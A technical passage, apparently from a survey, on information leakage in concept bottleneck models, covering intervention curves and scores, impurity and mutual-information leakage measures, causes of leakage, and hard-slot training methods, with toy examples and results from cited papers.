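Suppose the model has correctly predicted "black wings" and the user confirms it. Confirming replaces the slot's value with one that contains only the label. If accuracy falls, the head must have been using something else in the old value. This happened with the leaking slot, where confirming a correct concept erased the information about water and halved the accuracy.

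In practice, correcting concepts sometimes makes a model less accurate. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting more concepts could increase the error of standard models, both in random order and when starting with the least confident predictions. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with expert concept labels, and found that corrections raised the error of every model whose head had trained on predicted concepts, whatever the order. They suspected that the concept list was too limited and that the models leaked.

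Poor performance under intervention can have causes other than leakage, although Parisini and colleagues say it always indicates leakage. The negated slots in the XOR example carry no extra information, yet correcting one of them makes every answer wrong. A head that has only received values such as 0.7 and 0.2 may also respond badly to an exact 1 or 0.

The labels can also be at fault. Many researchers set a concept to 0 when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight, but a black tern whose wings are hidden still has black wings, so a 0 in that slot gives the head false information. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Interventions should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

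### Why a rising curve is weaker evidence

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily with each corrected group, and presents this as a sign of minimal leakage. But a steady rise does not rule out substantial leakage, because a correction can both repair a wrong concept and erase leaked information, and the curve shows only the net effect. If repairing the concepts adds 25 points of accuracy and erasing the leaked information removes 10, the curve still rises by 15 points.

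Once every single-number slot has a new value, the photograph no longer influences the answer, so the right-hand end of the curve depends only on the head, the labels and the replacement values. It therefore cannot show whether the encoder read "black wings" from the wings or from the breast. If a head trained on true labels is paired with an encoder that outputs coin flips, the curve starts near chance and climbs to the best accuracy the labels allow. It is steep because the slots' original values carried no information about the photograph.

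High accuracy after every concept is corrected is particularly easy to reach on CUB. Shin and colleagues report that correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on CUB, but only to about 29% on SkinCon. Because the usual CUB labels are the same for a whole species, the simulated user is in effect entering a code for the species. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, which have black underparts in most of the dataset's photographs but white ones in some. When the underparts are white, a correction helps only if the user enters "black", which contradicts the photograph. A real birdwatcher who entered "white" could push the model towards the wrong species.

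### The intervention score

Parisini and colleagues reduce the curve to one number:

intervention score = accuracy of a head trained on the true labels − accuracy of the tested model after all its concepts are corrected.

The first term accounts for heads that are too simple. For example, no linear head can get more than 75% on an XOR of two bits, so the score doesn't count the missing 25 points as leakage. The score uses only the end of the curve, so it doesn't depend on the order of corrections. A successfully trained hard model scores 0 by construction, because its head was trained on the true labels.

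The experiments compare pairs of models chosen for their nearly identical accuracy, to show what the ordinary measures miss. TabularToy is the only dataset here without images. Its input is seven numbers, it has three yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is "yes" if at least two of the concepts are present.

| Dataset | Slots and λ | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
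| TabularToy | Probabilities, 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | Probabilities, 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapes3D | Probabilities, 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

In all three datasets, a head trained on the true labels has essentially 100% accuracy. A score of 0.301 therefore means that the second TabularToy model drops to about 70% accuracy when given the true concept labels. The last Shapes3D model drops from 100% to about 33%, even though its slots already matched the labels when rounded.

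The Shapes3D pair is the cleanest comparison, because the two models differ only in the weight on the concept loss. The TabularToy models also differ in the type of slot, and for logits part of the drop could come from the choice of replacement value. Since Parisini and colleagues selected the pairs for their contrast, the table proves that such models exist and leaves open how common they are. (Across many more models, their two leakage measures correlate with the intervention score.)

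A score of zero is much less informative. The next table applies the formula to the earlier toy models and one variant. In the variant, the second factor n is a named concept with its own slot, but the head doesn't use that slot and still reads both concepts from the first one.

| Model | No corrections | One correction (average) | All corrected | Head trained on labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
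| Leaking slot, n unnamed | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Same slot, n named but its slot ignored | 100% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Swapped slots | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Negated slots | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The score detects only the second model. It misses the first because the concept list is incomplete. No head could get more than 50% from the label alone, so the score doesn't penalize the model's fall from 100% to 50%. The full curve shows that fall, as well as the dip in the swapped and negated models after a single correction, which disappears once all the concepts are corrected. A developer should therefore look at the whole curve, even though its middle part depends on the order of corrections.

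### Which value stands for a correct label?

The difficulty arises with logits because the logit for a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.9 for 0.95 and 6.9 for 0.999, but infinite for 1 and minus infinity for 0. Koh and colleagues therefore used the 5th and 95th percentiles instead.

Using a slot's 95th percentile to mean "present" is a problem when the concept is rare. Koh and colleagues kept concepts that occur in at least ten of the 200 CUB species, or about 5% of the photographs. For a concept at that limit, even if the slot ranks every bird correctly, the 95th percentile falls at the border between birds with the concept and birds without it, so it is about the lowest value among birds with the concept. For a still rarer concept, the value would belong to birds without it.

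Almudévar and colleagues object on more general grounds. The correct replacement, they argue, is a whole distribution, p(z | c), the slot values that go with a given label. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / p(c).

Inverting the sigmoid uses only p(c | z), the probability of the concept given the slot value, and ignores p(z), the distribution of slot values. The difference matters for a slot whose values form two peaks, as expected when some inputs have the concept and others don't. Suppose the peaks are equally large, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Given the label "present", most values lie around 3. The inverted sigmoid gives infinity, and the 95th percentile of all the slot's values is about 4.3, which only one in ten values in the upper peak exceeds. With either method, the head would receive an unusually strong signal that the concept is present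 every time.

They consider p(z) hard to estimate, but for a slot that holds one number, a histogram of its training values for each label would roughly estimate p(z | c) directly. Even sampling from the correct distribution would not fix the leaking slot. When the concept is present, that slot holds 0.95 or 0.90 equally often, so a value drawn at random would give the right n only half of the time. In their own models, the value to insert is clear because training has already pulled each slot towards a known value for each label.

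*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes another strategy, for models that predict a joint distribution over the logits instead of single values. Among the logits that are plausible under the predicted distribution, it chooses those that make the user's labels most probable. The replacement logits therefore depend partly on the encoder's estimate and can differ from photograph to photograph.

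### How the order changes the curve

Shin and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the next concept:

- at random
- the most uncertain prediction, with a probability closest to 0.5
- the prediction furthest from the true label, which is useful only as a benchmark because a real user would need to know the labels already
- the slot that contributes most to the class scores, measured by its value times the scores' sensitivity to it
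- the slot whose correction should change the answer most, averaged over the two possible labels
- the slot whose correction should reduce the uncertainty of the answer most

On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. When whole groups of concepts were corrected together, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first. For the same total correction effort, choosing concepts individually generally reduced the error more than correcting whole groups, probably because concepts in the same group repeat much of each other's information. Setting one overall limit on corrections for many photographs, so that the difficult ones got more, also helped.

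No intervention order was best in every setting. The last order on the list did worse than random order on CUB when the head was trained on predicted concepts. The reason for correcting uncertain concepts first is also incomplete, because a slot at 0.5 goes first even if the head ignores it, in which case correcting it doesn't change the answer.

Later work has mostly refined these ideas. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the concepts once in advance, favouring those that are informative about the answer and don't duplicate one another, and reports needing about a tenth as many corrections as random order. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares its model with two others when concepts are corrected in random order, by uncertainty, or by expected information gain (the sixth rule above). The order changed the accuracy curves, but its model had the largest area under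 the curve in every case. On CUB, with expected information gain, its area was 99.3%, compared with 96.2% for a hard model.

The order in which concepts are corrected can also hide damage. *TRACE* (2026) presents a model that assesses from three-dimensional scans how glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour, is responding to treatment. Six corrections in random order lowered its F1 score, averaged over four classes, from 0.481 to 0.392. When concepts were corrected in order of how much their correction had helped, the average score was 0.481 after every number of corrections from none to six, so correcting the top-ranked concepts did not measurably help. The ranking seems mainly to have delayed the harmful corrections, though *TRACE* concludes that it captures which concepts matter. The scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.123 before any corrections.

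### Why embedding models pass the test

An intervention on a concept embedding model only selects v⁺ or v⁻. Both vectors are computed from the photograph, so any other information in the selected vector remains after the correction.

We can rebuild the leaking slot in this form with v⁺ = (1, n) and v⁻ = (0, n), where n is again the unnamed factor. The slot is then (p, n), and a head that reads both numbers always gets the right pair (c, n). Setting p to the correct label leaves n unchanged, so accuracy stays at 100%. If the model had started with some wrong concepts, its curve would rise to 100%. The slot leaks as much as before, but the test now doesn't detect this.

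Training with RandInt adds to the effect, because its random interventions train the head to answer well when p is exactly 0 or 1. Espinosa Zarlenga compared leaky models on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. Intervention curves rose for models that were trained with interventions and whose interventions preserve the leaked content. They did not rise for embedding models trained without interventions, or for jointly trained models with logit slots. He therefore argues that leakage alone doesn't stop a model from responding to corrections, and that suitable training can make leaky models respond.

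Parisini and colleagues describe a less obvious way to pass, which they call alignment leakage. The aligned vector is the one that the correct label selects, v⁺ for a bird that has the concept and v⁻ for a bird that doesn't. Training with interventions rewards the encoder for putting clues about the answer into the aligned vector, because that is the one the head will receive. If only the aligned vector contains a clue to the species, a correct label improves the answer by delivering that clue, even if the head doesn't use the concept itself. They found alignment leakage in embedding models trained on TabularToy and CUB, but not on dSprites, Shapes3D or a set of skin lesions. It was stronger when training used more interventions and a larger λ. Embedding models with heavy leakage could reach an intervention score of about zero.

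A second test is to intervene with deliberately wrong labels. If the head ignores the concepts, neither correct nor wrong labels should change accuracy much. Huang, Lai and Yue tried both on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA. Their model, a standard one with an added penalty for grouping filters, gained almost as much from correct labels as the standard model did, and lost more from wrong labels than the embedding model. On CUB the embedding model also gained less from correct labels. This is consistent with part of the embedding model's answer bypassing the concept values, although each curve comes from a single training run. Huang, Lai and Yue describe the result as responsiveness and warn against reading it as a direct measurement of leakage. Alignment leakage is one reason for caution, because a wrong label then selects the vector without the clue, and accuracy falls just as it would in a model that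 used the concept properly.

Two further checks avoid this problem. The first is to correct every concept on two photographs with identical labels. A model with single-number slots and no side channel must then give the same answer for both, so if an embedding model gives different answers, the difference came from the rest of the vectors. The second is to look for a negative intervention score. In the rebuilt example, a head trained on the labels gets 50% and the corrected model gets 100%, so the score is −0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga applies the same reasoning to a model with a large side channel. After several corrections, that model was more accurate than a model without leakage that had received all 22 labels, so it was probably using information that the labels don't contain.

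## How is the extra information in a slot measured, and what makes it grow?

Researchers measure the extra information in a slot by checking how much the slot reveals beyond its concept's label. They either estimate mutual information with a statistical formula or train a helper, a small separate model, to predict a target from the slot values. The target can be another named concept, the answer, or a factor that the researchers know but deliberately left off the concept list. The extra information tends to grow when the concept loss has too little weight, when slots can hold more than the labels do, when the concept list is incomplete, and when the head is too simple for the task.

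### Looking for other concepts in a slot

The oracle impurity score, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, introduced, looks for information about other named concepts. For every slot i and every concept j, a helper learns to predict concept j from slot i alone. Call its AUC Aᵢⱼ. A second helper does the same from the true label of concept i, and its AUC is Bᵢⱼ. If black wings and black bills usually occur together, the label for one also predicts the other, and the second set of AUCs allows for that. With k concepts,

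oracle impurity = (2/k) × √(Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²).

The score is 0 if every slot predicts every concept exactly as well as the slot's own label does. Suppose there are two independent concepts and each slot predicts its own concept perfectly, but slot 1 also predicts concept 2 with an AUC of 0.8, where slot 1's label would give 0.5. Only that AUC differs from the label's, by 0.3, and the score is 0.3.

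Because the formula squares the differences, it also counts shortfalls. If each of the two slots predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.9 and contains nothing else, the score is 0.14, although nothing has leaked.

Two slots can also together reveal a concept that neither reveals alone. Suppose slots 2 and 3 each carry an extra bit, and concept 1 is present exactly when those bits differ. The oracle score doesn't rise, but the niche impurity score, from the same paper, is meant for such cases. For each concept, it sets aside the most closely related slots, called the concept's niche, and a helper predicts the concept from all the remaining slots together. The score is the helper's AUC averaged over all concepts and over every threshold for admitting a slot to the niche. A score of 0.5 means the helpers do no better than chance. In this example, the helper predicts concept 1 perfectly and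 the other two concepts at chance, so the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* recommends the two scores because they don't assume independent concepts. That is only partly true of the niche score, which never subtracts what the other labels would reveal about a concept. Suppose concepts 2 and 3 are independent fair coin flips, and concept 1 is present exactly when they differ. No two of the three are correlated, so each concept's niche is its own slot. But any two of the labels determine the third, so perfectly clean slots would get the worst possible score, 1.

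Alshami and colleagues propose a purity score that instead starts from a concept and searches for the slots that match it. They compare every label with every slot using the variation of information, H(Cⱼ | Zᵢ) + H(Zᵢ | Cⱼ), which is 0 when each determines the other. They turn this distance into an agreement score, and purity is the gap between the scores of a concept's best and second-best matching slots, averaged over concepts. The best match need not be the slot named after the concept, so two slots that encode each other's concepts still count as pure. Two concepts that nearly always occur together will lower the score, even if their slots hold no extra information.

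All three scores compare slots with the labels of named concepts, so they can't detect an unnamed factor such as whether the bird is standing on water. They also can't detect which part of the photograph a slot depends on, which is why the impurity scores missed the locality failures that Raman and colleagues found.

### Looking for the answer

Parisini and colleagues call their task leakage formula the concepts-task leakage score. For the leaking slot, which reveals both bits of the answer while its label reveals one, the score is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. The label terms in this formula and their interconcept one are easy to estimate by counting. The slot terms are much harder because they require estimating mutual information for numbers that can take any value.

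*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* takes all the slots together and asks what they add for someone who already knows all the labels:

I(Y; Z | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Z, C).

To estimate leakage, the paper trains two helpers to predict the answer, one from the labels alone and the other from both the labels and the slots. Each helper's average of −log q, where q is the probability it gives to the correct answer, estimates the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the first helper's average is 1.2 bits and the second's is 0.9, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.3 bits.

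This only works if the helpers' probabilities are realistic. A helper that is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99.9% probability to its choices has a very large loss when it is wrong, which makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is. The paper corrects for this with temperature scaling, which divides a helper's raw scores by a single number chosen to match its confidence to its accuracy, without changing its choices.

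Even then, each helper's loss is on average at least as high as the true uncertainty, so both terms are overestimates. The second helper has more inputs, so it can overfit more easily. If its loss exceeds the first helper's, the estimate is negative, even though true leakage can't be. The paper's experiments produced some negative values, frequently with random forests but rarely with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

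Those experiments used artificial data with a known source of leakage. A random projection of the first b input features determined the concept labels, the remaining features leaked into the slots, and the answer depended on both. As b grew, fewer features were left to leak, and the estimates fell in almost every configuration. This confirms that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that its size is correct, because the paper had no exact number of bits to compare it with.

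### Looking for a factor left off the list

Sometimes researchers know more about the data than they tell the model. In one of their tests on CUB, Almudévar and colleagues used attributes from twelve randomly chosen groups as concepts and withheld the other fifteen groups. They then trained one helper to predict a withheld attribute N from the concept labels and another to predict it from the labels and the slots. The uncertainty reduction ratio is

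[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N),

averaged over the withheld factors. If a withheld attribute is a fair coin flip, the labels say nothing about it and the slots reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.7, the ratio is 30%.

Only this measure can detect extra information unrelated to both the answer and the other concepts. But it requires labels for the factor, and a developer with an incomplete list usually has no labels for what is missing.

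The percentages are also hard to compare between datasets. The ratio cannot exceed H(N | C)/H(N), the share of uncertainty about the withheld concepts that remains once the labels are known. If the named concepts already predict the withheld ones, this share is small, and a slot might carry nearly all the remaining information but still score only a few percent. That probably explains the low values on CUB, where even an ordinary network with no concept training reached only 3.8%.

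### The measures applied to known cases

The earlier toy models show how much the measures differ on the same slots. In the last row, one slot carries c₁ and n₁, the other carries c₂ and n₂, and the answer is n₁ XOR n₂. The concepts-task column gives the highest value for any slot, and niches depend on correlation.

| Model | Oracle impurity | Niche impurity | Concepts-task | Interconcept | I(Y; Z \| C) | Uncertainty reduction |
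|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking slot, n unnamed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | only one slot | 1 bit | 100% |
| Same slot, n named but its slot ignored | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 bits | nothing withheld |
| Swapped slots | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | nothing withheld |
| Negated slots | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | nothing withheld |
| Leak split over two slots | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |

Naming n completely changes the measurements in the first two rows, although the first slot is identical. Once n is on the list, the labels determine the answer, so I(Y; Z | C) must be 0 whatever the slots contain. The impurity scores can detect n only once it is named.

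The last row is the hardest case for the concepts-task score, which examines one slot at a time. Averaging makes the problem worse. Alshami and colleagues report the mean over all concepts, so if one of 112 slots scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, the mean is below 0.005.

No measure of information will catch the negated slots. Only a comparison with the labels does.

### How well the scores predict a model's behaviour

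Parisini and colleagues first checked their scores on hard models, whose slots hold only 0 or 1 and whose heads were trained on the true labels. These models should leak very little. The leakage scores were close to zero, but the oracle impurity score was not, perhaps partly because it counts a slot's ordinary mistakes as impurity.

The near-zero values are weaker evidence than they may seem, though. In the usual version of CUB, the species determines every label, so the information a label carries about the answer equals the label's entropy. A hard slot can carry no more than its own entropy. The concepts-task score is therefore 0 unless "present" and "absent" are more evenly balanced in the slot than in the label. Even a hard slot that held a different concept of the same frequency would score 0.

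The second check was whether the scores predict what happens when a user corrects the concepts. The intervention score is the accuracy a fully corrected model loses relative to a head trained on labels. Its correlation with the concepts-task score ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 across six dataset settings. A model with a higher leakage score therefore usually responds worse to corrections, but at 0.54 there are many exceptions. A perfect correlation should not be expected, since the leaking slot, for example, has a concepts-task score of 0.5 but an intervention score of 0.

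Almudévar and colleagues similarly tested whether the oracle impurity score could replace the uncertainty reduction ratio when a developer has no labels for the withheld factors. The rank correlation between the two measures across models was between 0.81 and 0.90 on four datasets and 0.66 on AwA2. The impurity score can't detect an unnamed factor, so the rankings presumably agree because a model that does little to keep one kind of extra information out of its slots also does little to keep out the other. But each correlation was computed from fewer than ten models, three of which are versions of the same design with different penalty weights, so it may not hold for a new architecture.

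### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to identify four causes of the extra information. The first is weak supervision of the concepts, or a small weight λ on the concept loss. Joint training lets a slot drift from its label whenever the reduction in answer loss exceeds λ times the increase in concept loss, so a smaller λ allows more drift. For example, their two Shapes3D models differed only in λ but responded very differently to corrections. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* found the same relationship in a preliminary experiment with jointly trained soft models, where its leakage estimate fell steadily as λ rose.

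The second cause is a slot that can hold more than its label. A binary label has at most 1 bit of entropy, and so does a hard slot. A graded number has room for the concept and a good deal else, and a vector has more room still. Alshami and colleagues computed the concepts-task score on three datasets and found almost no leakage in hard models, with higher scores in models whose slots hold graded values or vectors. (For hard slots, part of this is the arithmetic just described.)

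The third cause is an incomplete concept list. Training on the task then rewards the model for encoding useful information that the concept labels lack, and the slots are the only place to put it. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, an incomplete list increased leakage in eight of nine classes of model.

The effect can be large, as on PartImageNet, one of the datasets that Alshami and colleagues used. It has 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, all of them object parts, and many classes share the same parts. A head trained on the true concept labels identifies the class only about 12% of the time, and hard models reached 9% or 10%. Three models with graded or vector slots had a concept accuracy of 98% or 99% and a class accuracy between 71% and 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. Roughly 60 percentage points of these three models' class accuracy therefore came from something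 other than the concepts.

A soft slot can stay on the correct side of 0.5 in every photograph and still vary enough to identify the class. Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy probably limits how much extra information soft slots carry, but their own figures for PartImageNet make that hard to believe.

### How a simple head pushes its work into the slots

The fourth cause is a head that is too simple to represent the true rule. This increased leakage in seven of the nine model classes. It is the least obvious cause because it operates even when the concept list is complete and every label is correct.

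Suppose two concepts are independent fair coin flips and the answer is c₁ XOR c₂. The labels determine the answer, so extra information in the slots can't add anything about it. But a linear head, which adds up the weighted slots and answers 1 if the total falls on one side of a threshold, can't compute XOR from slots that hold exactly 0 or 1, whatever its weights. If it answers 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), then each concept alone moves the total across the threshold. Both together move it further in the same direction, so the head also answers 1 for (1, 1), although the correct answer is 0.

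The encoder is usually a deep network and can compute an XOR easily. Joint training adjusts encoder and head together, so if the head can't perform the non-linear step, the answer loss rewards the encoder for performing it and passing on the result. Here is one way to do this with logit slots:

| c₁ | c₂ | Answer | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −16 | 6 | −10 |
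| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −16 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The linear head adds the two slots and answers 1 if the sum is below −9. Its answer is always right. Each slot also matches its label every time, giving the correct value a probability of at least 98%. A user who looked at the display would see two concepts predicted accurately and with high confidence, and a simple rule.

But slot 1 now depends on c₂ as well as its own concept. It holds −4 or −16 when its own concept is absent, and 6 or 4 when that concept is present. Either slot alone determines the answer, whereas either label alone gives no information about it, so both slots have the maximum concepts-task score of 1. The interconcept score is also 1. I(Y; Z | C) is 0 because the labels together already determine the answer, so a developer who relied on this measure would not detect the extra information.

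The arrangement adds little to the concept loss, which averages about 0.01 nats per slot. Multiplying all the logits by ten would reduce it further. A linear head can bring the answer loss close to zero with these slots, but with clean slots it can do no better than 0.69, the loss from giving each answer a probability of one half.

Extra information is harder to encode in slots that hold probabilities. A linear head on two probabilities can compute an XOR only if some slot is at least 0.25 away from its label for at least one combination of labels, and the concept loss penalises that heavily. Logits avoid this obstacle because their range is unbounded. A developer who combines logit slots with a simple head, chosen for readability, may therefore still get a model whose slots are unreadable.

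A more flexible head removes the incentive to put extra information in the slots, because it can compute the XOR from clean slots. Its weights are harder to interpret, but the non-linear step happens where a user would expect it.

### Why the estimates are unreliable

The toy calculations above use exact probabilities. With real models, researchers have to estimate from a limited set of photographs, so the result can be too high or too low.

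A common way to estimate mutual information is to divide the slot's range into intervals and count how often each answer occurs in each one. Wide intervals can hide leakage. With only two intervals, split at 0.5, the leaking slot appears to have none. Intervals that are too narrow make the estimate show leakage that isn't there. If a slot holds its concept's label plus a little meaningless noise, and the intervals are so narrow that no two photographs share one, each occupied interval contains a single answer and the slot appears to determine the answer completely. In the fair-coin example, this slot would get a concepts-task score of 0.5, the same as the leaking one. The entropy of a graded slot, which appears in the interconcept score, also depends on interval width.

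The problem is far worse when each slot is a vector. If the vector has 16 numbers and an analyst divides each number's range into only two intervals, there are 65,536 possible cells. CUB has 11,788 photographs, so most cells are empty and many of the others contain only one photograph. More sophisticated estimators reduce this bias, but they also need far more data as the number of dimensions grows.

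A helper avoids the cells but tends to underestimate the information in the slot instead, because it may not have found the pattern that carries over to new data. Its result is best read as the amount of information that particular helper could extract.

### Evidence on embedding models

These estimation problems matter most for concept embedding models, whose slots are vectors. The concepts-task score subtracts the information in a binary label from the information in the slot. Simple counting gives a nearly exact value for the label, but the estimate for a vector has a bias of unknown size, so the score would include that bias as well as the leakage. Parisini and colleagues therefore couldn't compare the vectors directly with the labels.

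Their evidence is still substantial. They found considerable leakage in embedding models at every setting they tried. They describe leakage about the answer as present by design, because the encoder computes each vector afresh from the photograph. They also found interconcept leakage and alignment leakage. Alignment leakage is easier to establish than the other kinds because it concerns the difference between the vector that the correct label selects and the one that it doesn't. Both vectors have the same number of dimensions, so similar biases should largely cancel.

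The uncertainty reduction ratio also allows a fairer comparison, because it uses the same kind of helper for every model. Almudévar and colleagues found that embedding models retained more information about withheld, task-relevant factors than standard concept bottleneck models on MPI3D (43% against 28%), a set of pictures of a robot arm holding an object, and on CIFAR-10 (27% against 19%). On Shapes3D, CUB and AwA2, the differences were within the variation between runs. Only two of the datasets had factors that were irrelevant to the answer, and in both, the embedding models retained about twice as much information about those factors as the standard models.

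So there is good evidence that embedding models leak, but not that they always leak more than standard models. Embedding models also seem to spread information about the answer more widely across slots. When Alshami and colleagues removed slots one after another, starting with those that mattered most for the correct class, embedding models lost accuracy more slowly than any other design on all three datasets.

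### Benchmarks with a known rule

On real photographs, nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the answer or how many labels are wrong. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. CUB appeared in 72 of the papers, and each of the ten most popular datasets had at least one defect, such as noisy or missing labels. To avoid these problems, the paper provides generators for artificial data, in which the rule linking concepts to the answer is known and a researcher can change one property at a time.

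One generator draws Sudoku boards, and the model must decide whether each is valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The list is complete and the rule is exact, so failures come from concept detection or from the head. Even if each concept is wrong only 1% of the time, independently, the model will misjudge about 24% of valid boards. When Skirzyński and colleagues reduced the resolution of the pictures, each concept became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

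The other generator draws cartoon robots of two fictional types. The type depends on body parts, including whether the feet are flat or pointed, and feet come in ten varieties. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on robots with only six of these varieties and replaced the general concept "pointed feet" with one concept per variety. In the test, 40% of the robots had feet of a variety not seen in training. The correct label for every foot concept on these robots is "absent", so the labels no longer show whether the feet are flat or pointed. Even after a user had corrected every concept, a standard model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

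An embedding model's vectors have room for the missing information, and here they did contain it. A helper trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the foot shape with 99% accuracy. But helpers trained only on robots with familiar feet were right between 30% and 90% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. The model's own head had also been trained only on robots with familiar feet, and the model made little use of the information. Even with perfect corrections, it didn't outperform an ordinary network.

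Mutual information can't capture this difference, because it has the same value whether the head can use the information easily or not at all. A slot can therefore have a high leakage score even if the head doesn't use the leaked information. The score measures how much a suitable model could extract from the slot, and a separate test is needed to find out whether the head can extract it.

Skirzyński and colleagues used such a test on models whose concept labels or concept lists came from automated tools such as CLIP. In one experiment, replacing a standard model's concepts with their true labels reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The drop could have come from wrong automated labels, which would have taught the head a rule that didn't fit the true ones. To check, they instead replaced the concepts with the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, and accuracy fell by a similar amount.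 Rounding changes none of the displayed concepts and adds no new facts, so this loss must come from erasing information in the unrounded values. The same thing happened on two real datasets.

This test needs no concept labels, and it avoids the weakness of ordinary intervention curves, where correcting wrong concepts can hide the loss of leaked information. It works best for slots that hold a single number, because the extra information in an embedding slot survives rounding just as it survives a correction. The embedding models in these experiments lost almost no accuracy on the automated concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to those models needing an intervention for only about 5% of the robots, but the extra information that survives in the vectors would have the same effect.

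## Which training methods keep a slot to its own concept?

A developer can restrict what the head sees, restrict what the slot holds, or reduce the benefit of putting anything but the concept into the slot. The strictest method, which *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* recommended in 2021, is to train the head on the true labels and pass it only zeros and ones at test time. This lowers accuracy. Most later methods try to recover the lost accuracy, or to keep other information out of graded slots in other ways.

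### A head that sees only zeros and ones

Independent training controls what the head learns, but not what the slots hold. In the earlier toy model, the slot for a present concept held 0.95 or 0.90, depending on whether the bird was standing on water. A head trained on true labels has only received a 1 for a present concept, so it can't have learned what the difference between 0.95 and 0.90 means. That difference still reaches the head at test time and can shift the answer in unintended ways.

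Hard slots remove the difference. The simplest way is to round each probability. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead treat the probability as the chance of drawing a 1. Their model draws 200 complete lists of zeros and ones for each photograph, the head gives an answer for each list, and the model averages the answers. This approximates

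p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all possible lists c.

A hard slot can carry information beyond its label only if it is sometimes wrong, because its errors can follow a pattern. At 97% label agreement, the errors can carry up to 0.19 bits per slot, or about 22 bits over 112 slots, which is more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that hard slots can leak through concepts that are irrelevant to the answer. Hard slots therefore work best with independent training, in which the head is trained on true labels. The slots can carry little extra information, and the head cannot learn to decode their errors because it never sees them in training.

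*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* attributes the loss of accuracy to training the encoder and the head separately, which keeps them from adapting to each other. Havasi and colleagues point to two other causes. An incomplete concept list limits any head that sees only the concepts. Standard encoders also predict each concept separately, which a developer can fix without going back to soft values.

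### Why dependence between concepts matters

Suppose four bird species differ in wing colour. One has black wings, one brown, one grey and one some other colour, and the concept list includes only black, brown and grey. For a dim photograph, the encoder gives black a probability of 0.4 and brown and grey 0.3 each, so the best guess is the black-winged species. But all three probabilities round to 0, so the head receives "none of these colours" and predicts the fourth species, even though the three probabilities add up to 1 and leave no probability for it.

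Drawing each concept separately doesn't help, because 29% of the lists (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7) then contain no wing colour and another 26% contain two or three. Lists with black and no other wing colour make up 20%. If the model must instead draw exactly one of the three colours, it draws black in 40% of the lists, brown in 30% and grey in 30%, and the averaged answer is right.

A soft head could have found the same answer by comparing 0.4 with 0.3. So part of the accuracy that soft slots gain over hard ones comes from legitimate information about the concepts. Hard slots can achieve that part of the gain with a model of how the concepts depend on each other.

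Havasi and colleagues do this with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones as additional inputs:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

When a user corrects a concept, later concepts adjust because the encoder takes the corrected value as an input. To update earlier concepts, the model weights each drawn list by the probability that it would have led to the corrected value. Suppose the model draws "black wings" first, half of the time, and then gives "black breast" a probability of 0.9 with black wings and 0.1 without. If the user confirms a black breast, each list with black wings gets nine times the weight of a list without them, and the probability of black wings rises from 50% to 90%.

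The table shows their results on CUB. The first column of figures is much stricter than the usual concept accuracy, because a photograph counts as correct only if all 112 of its concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
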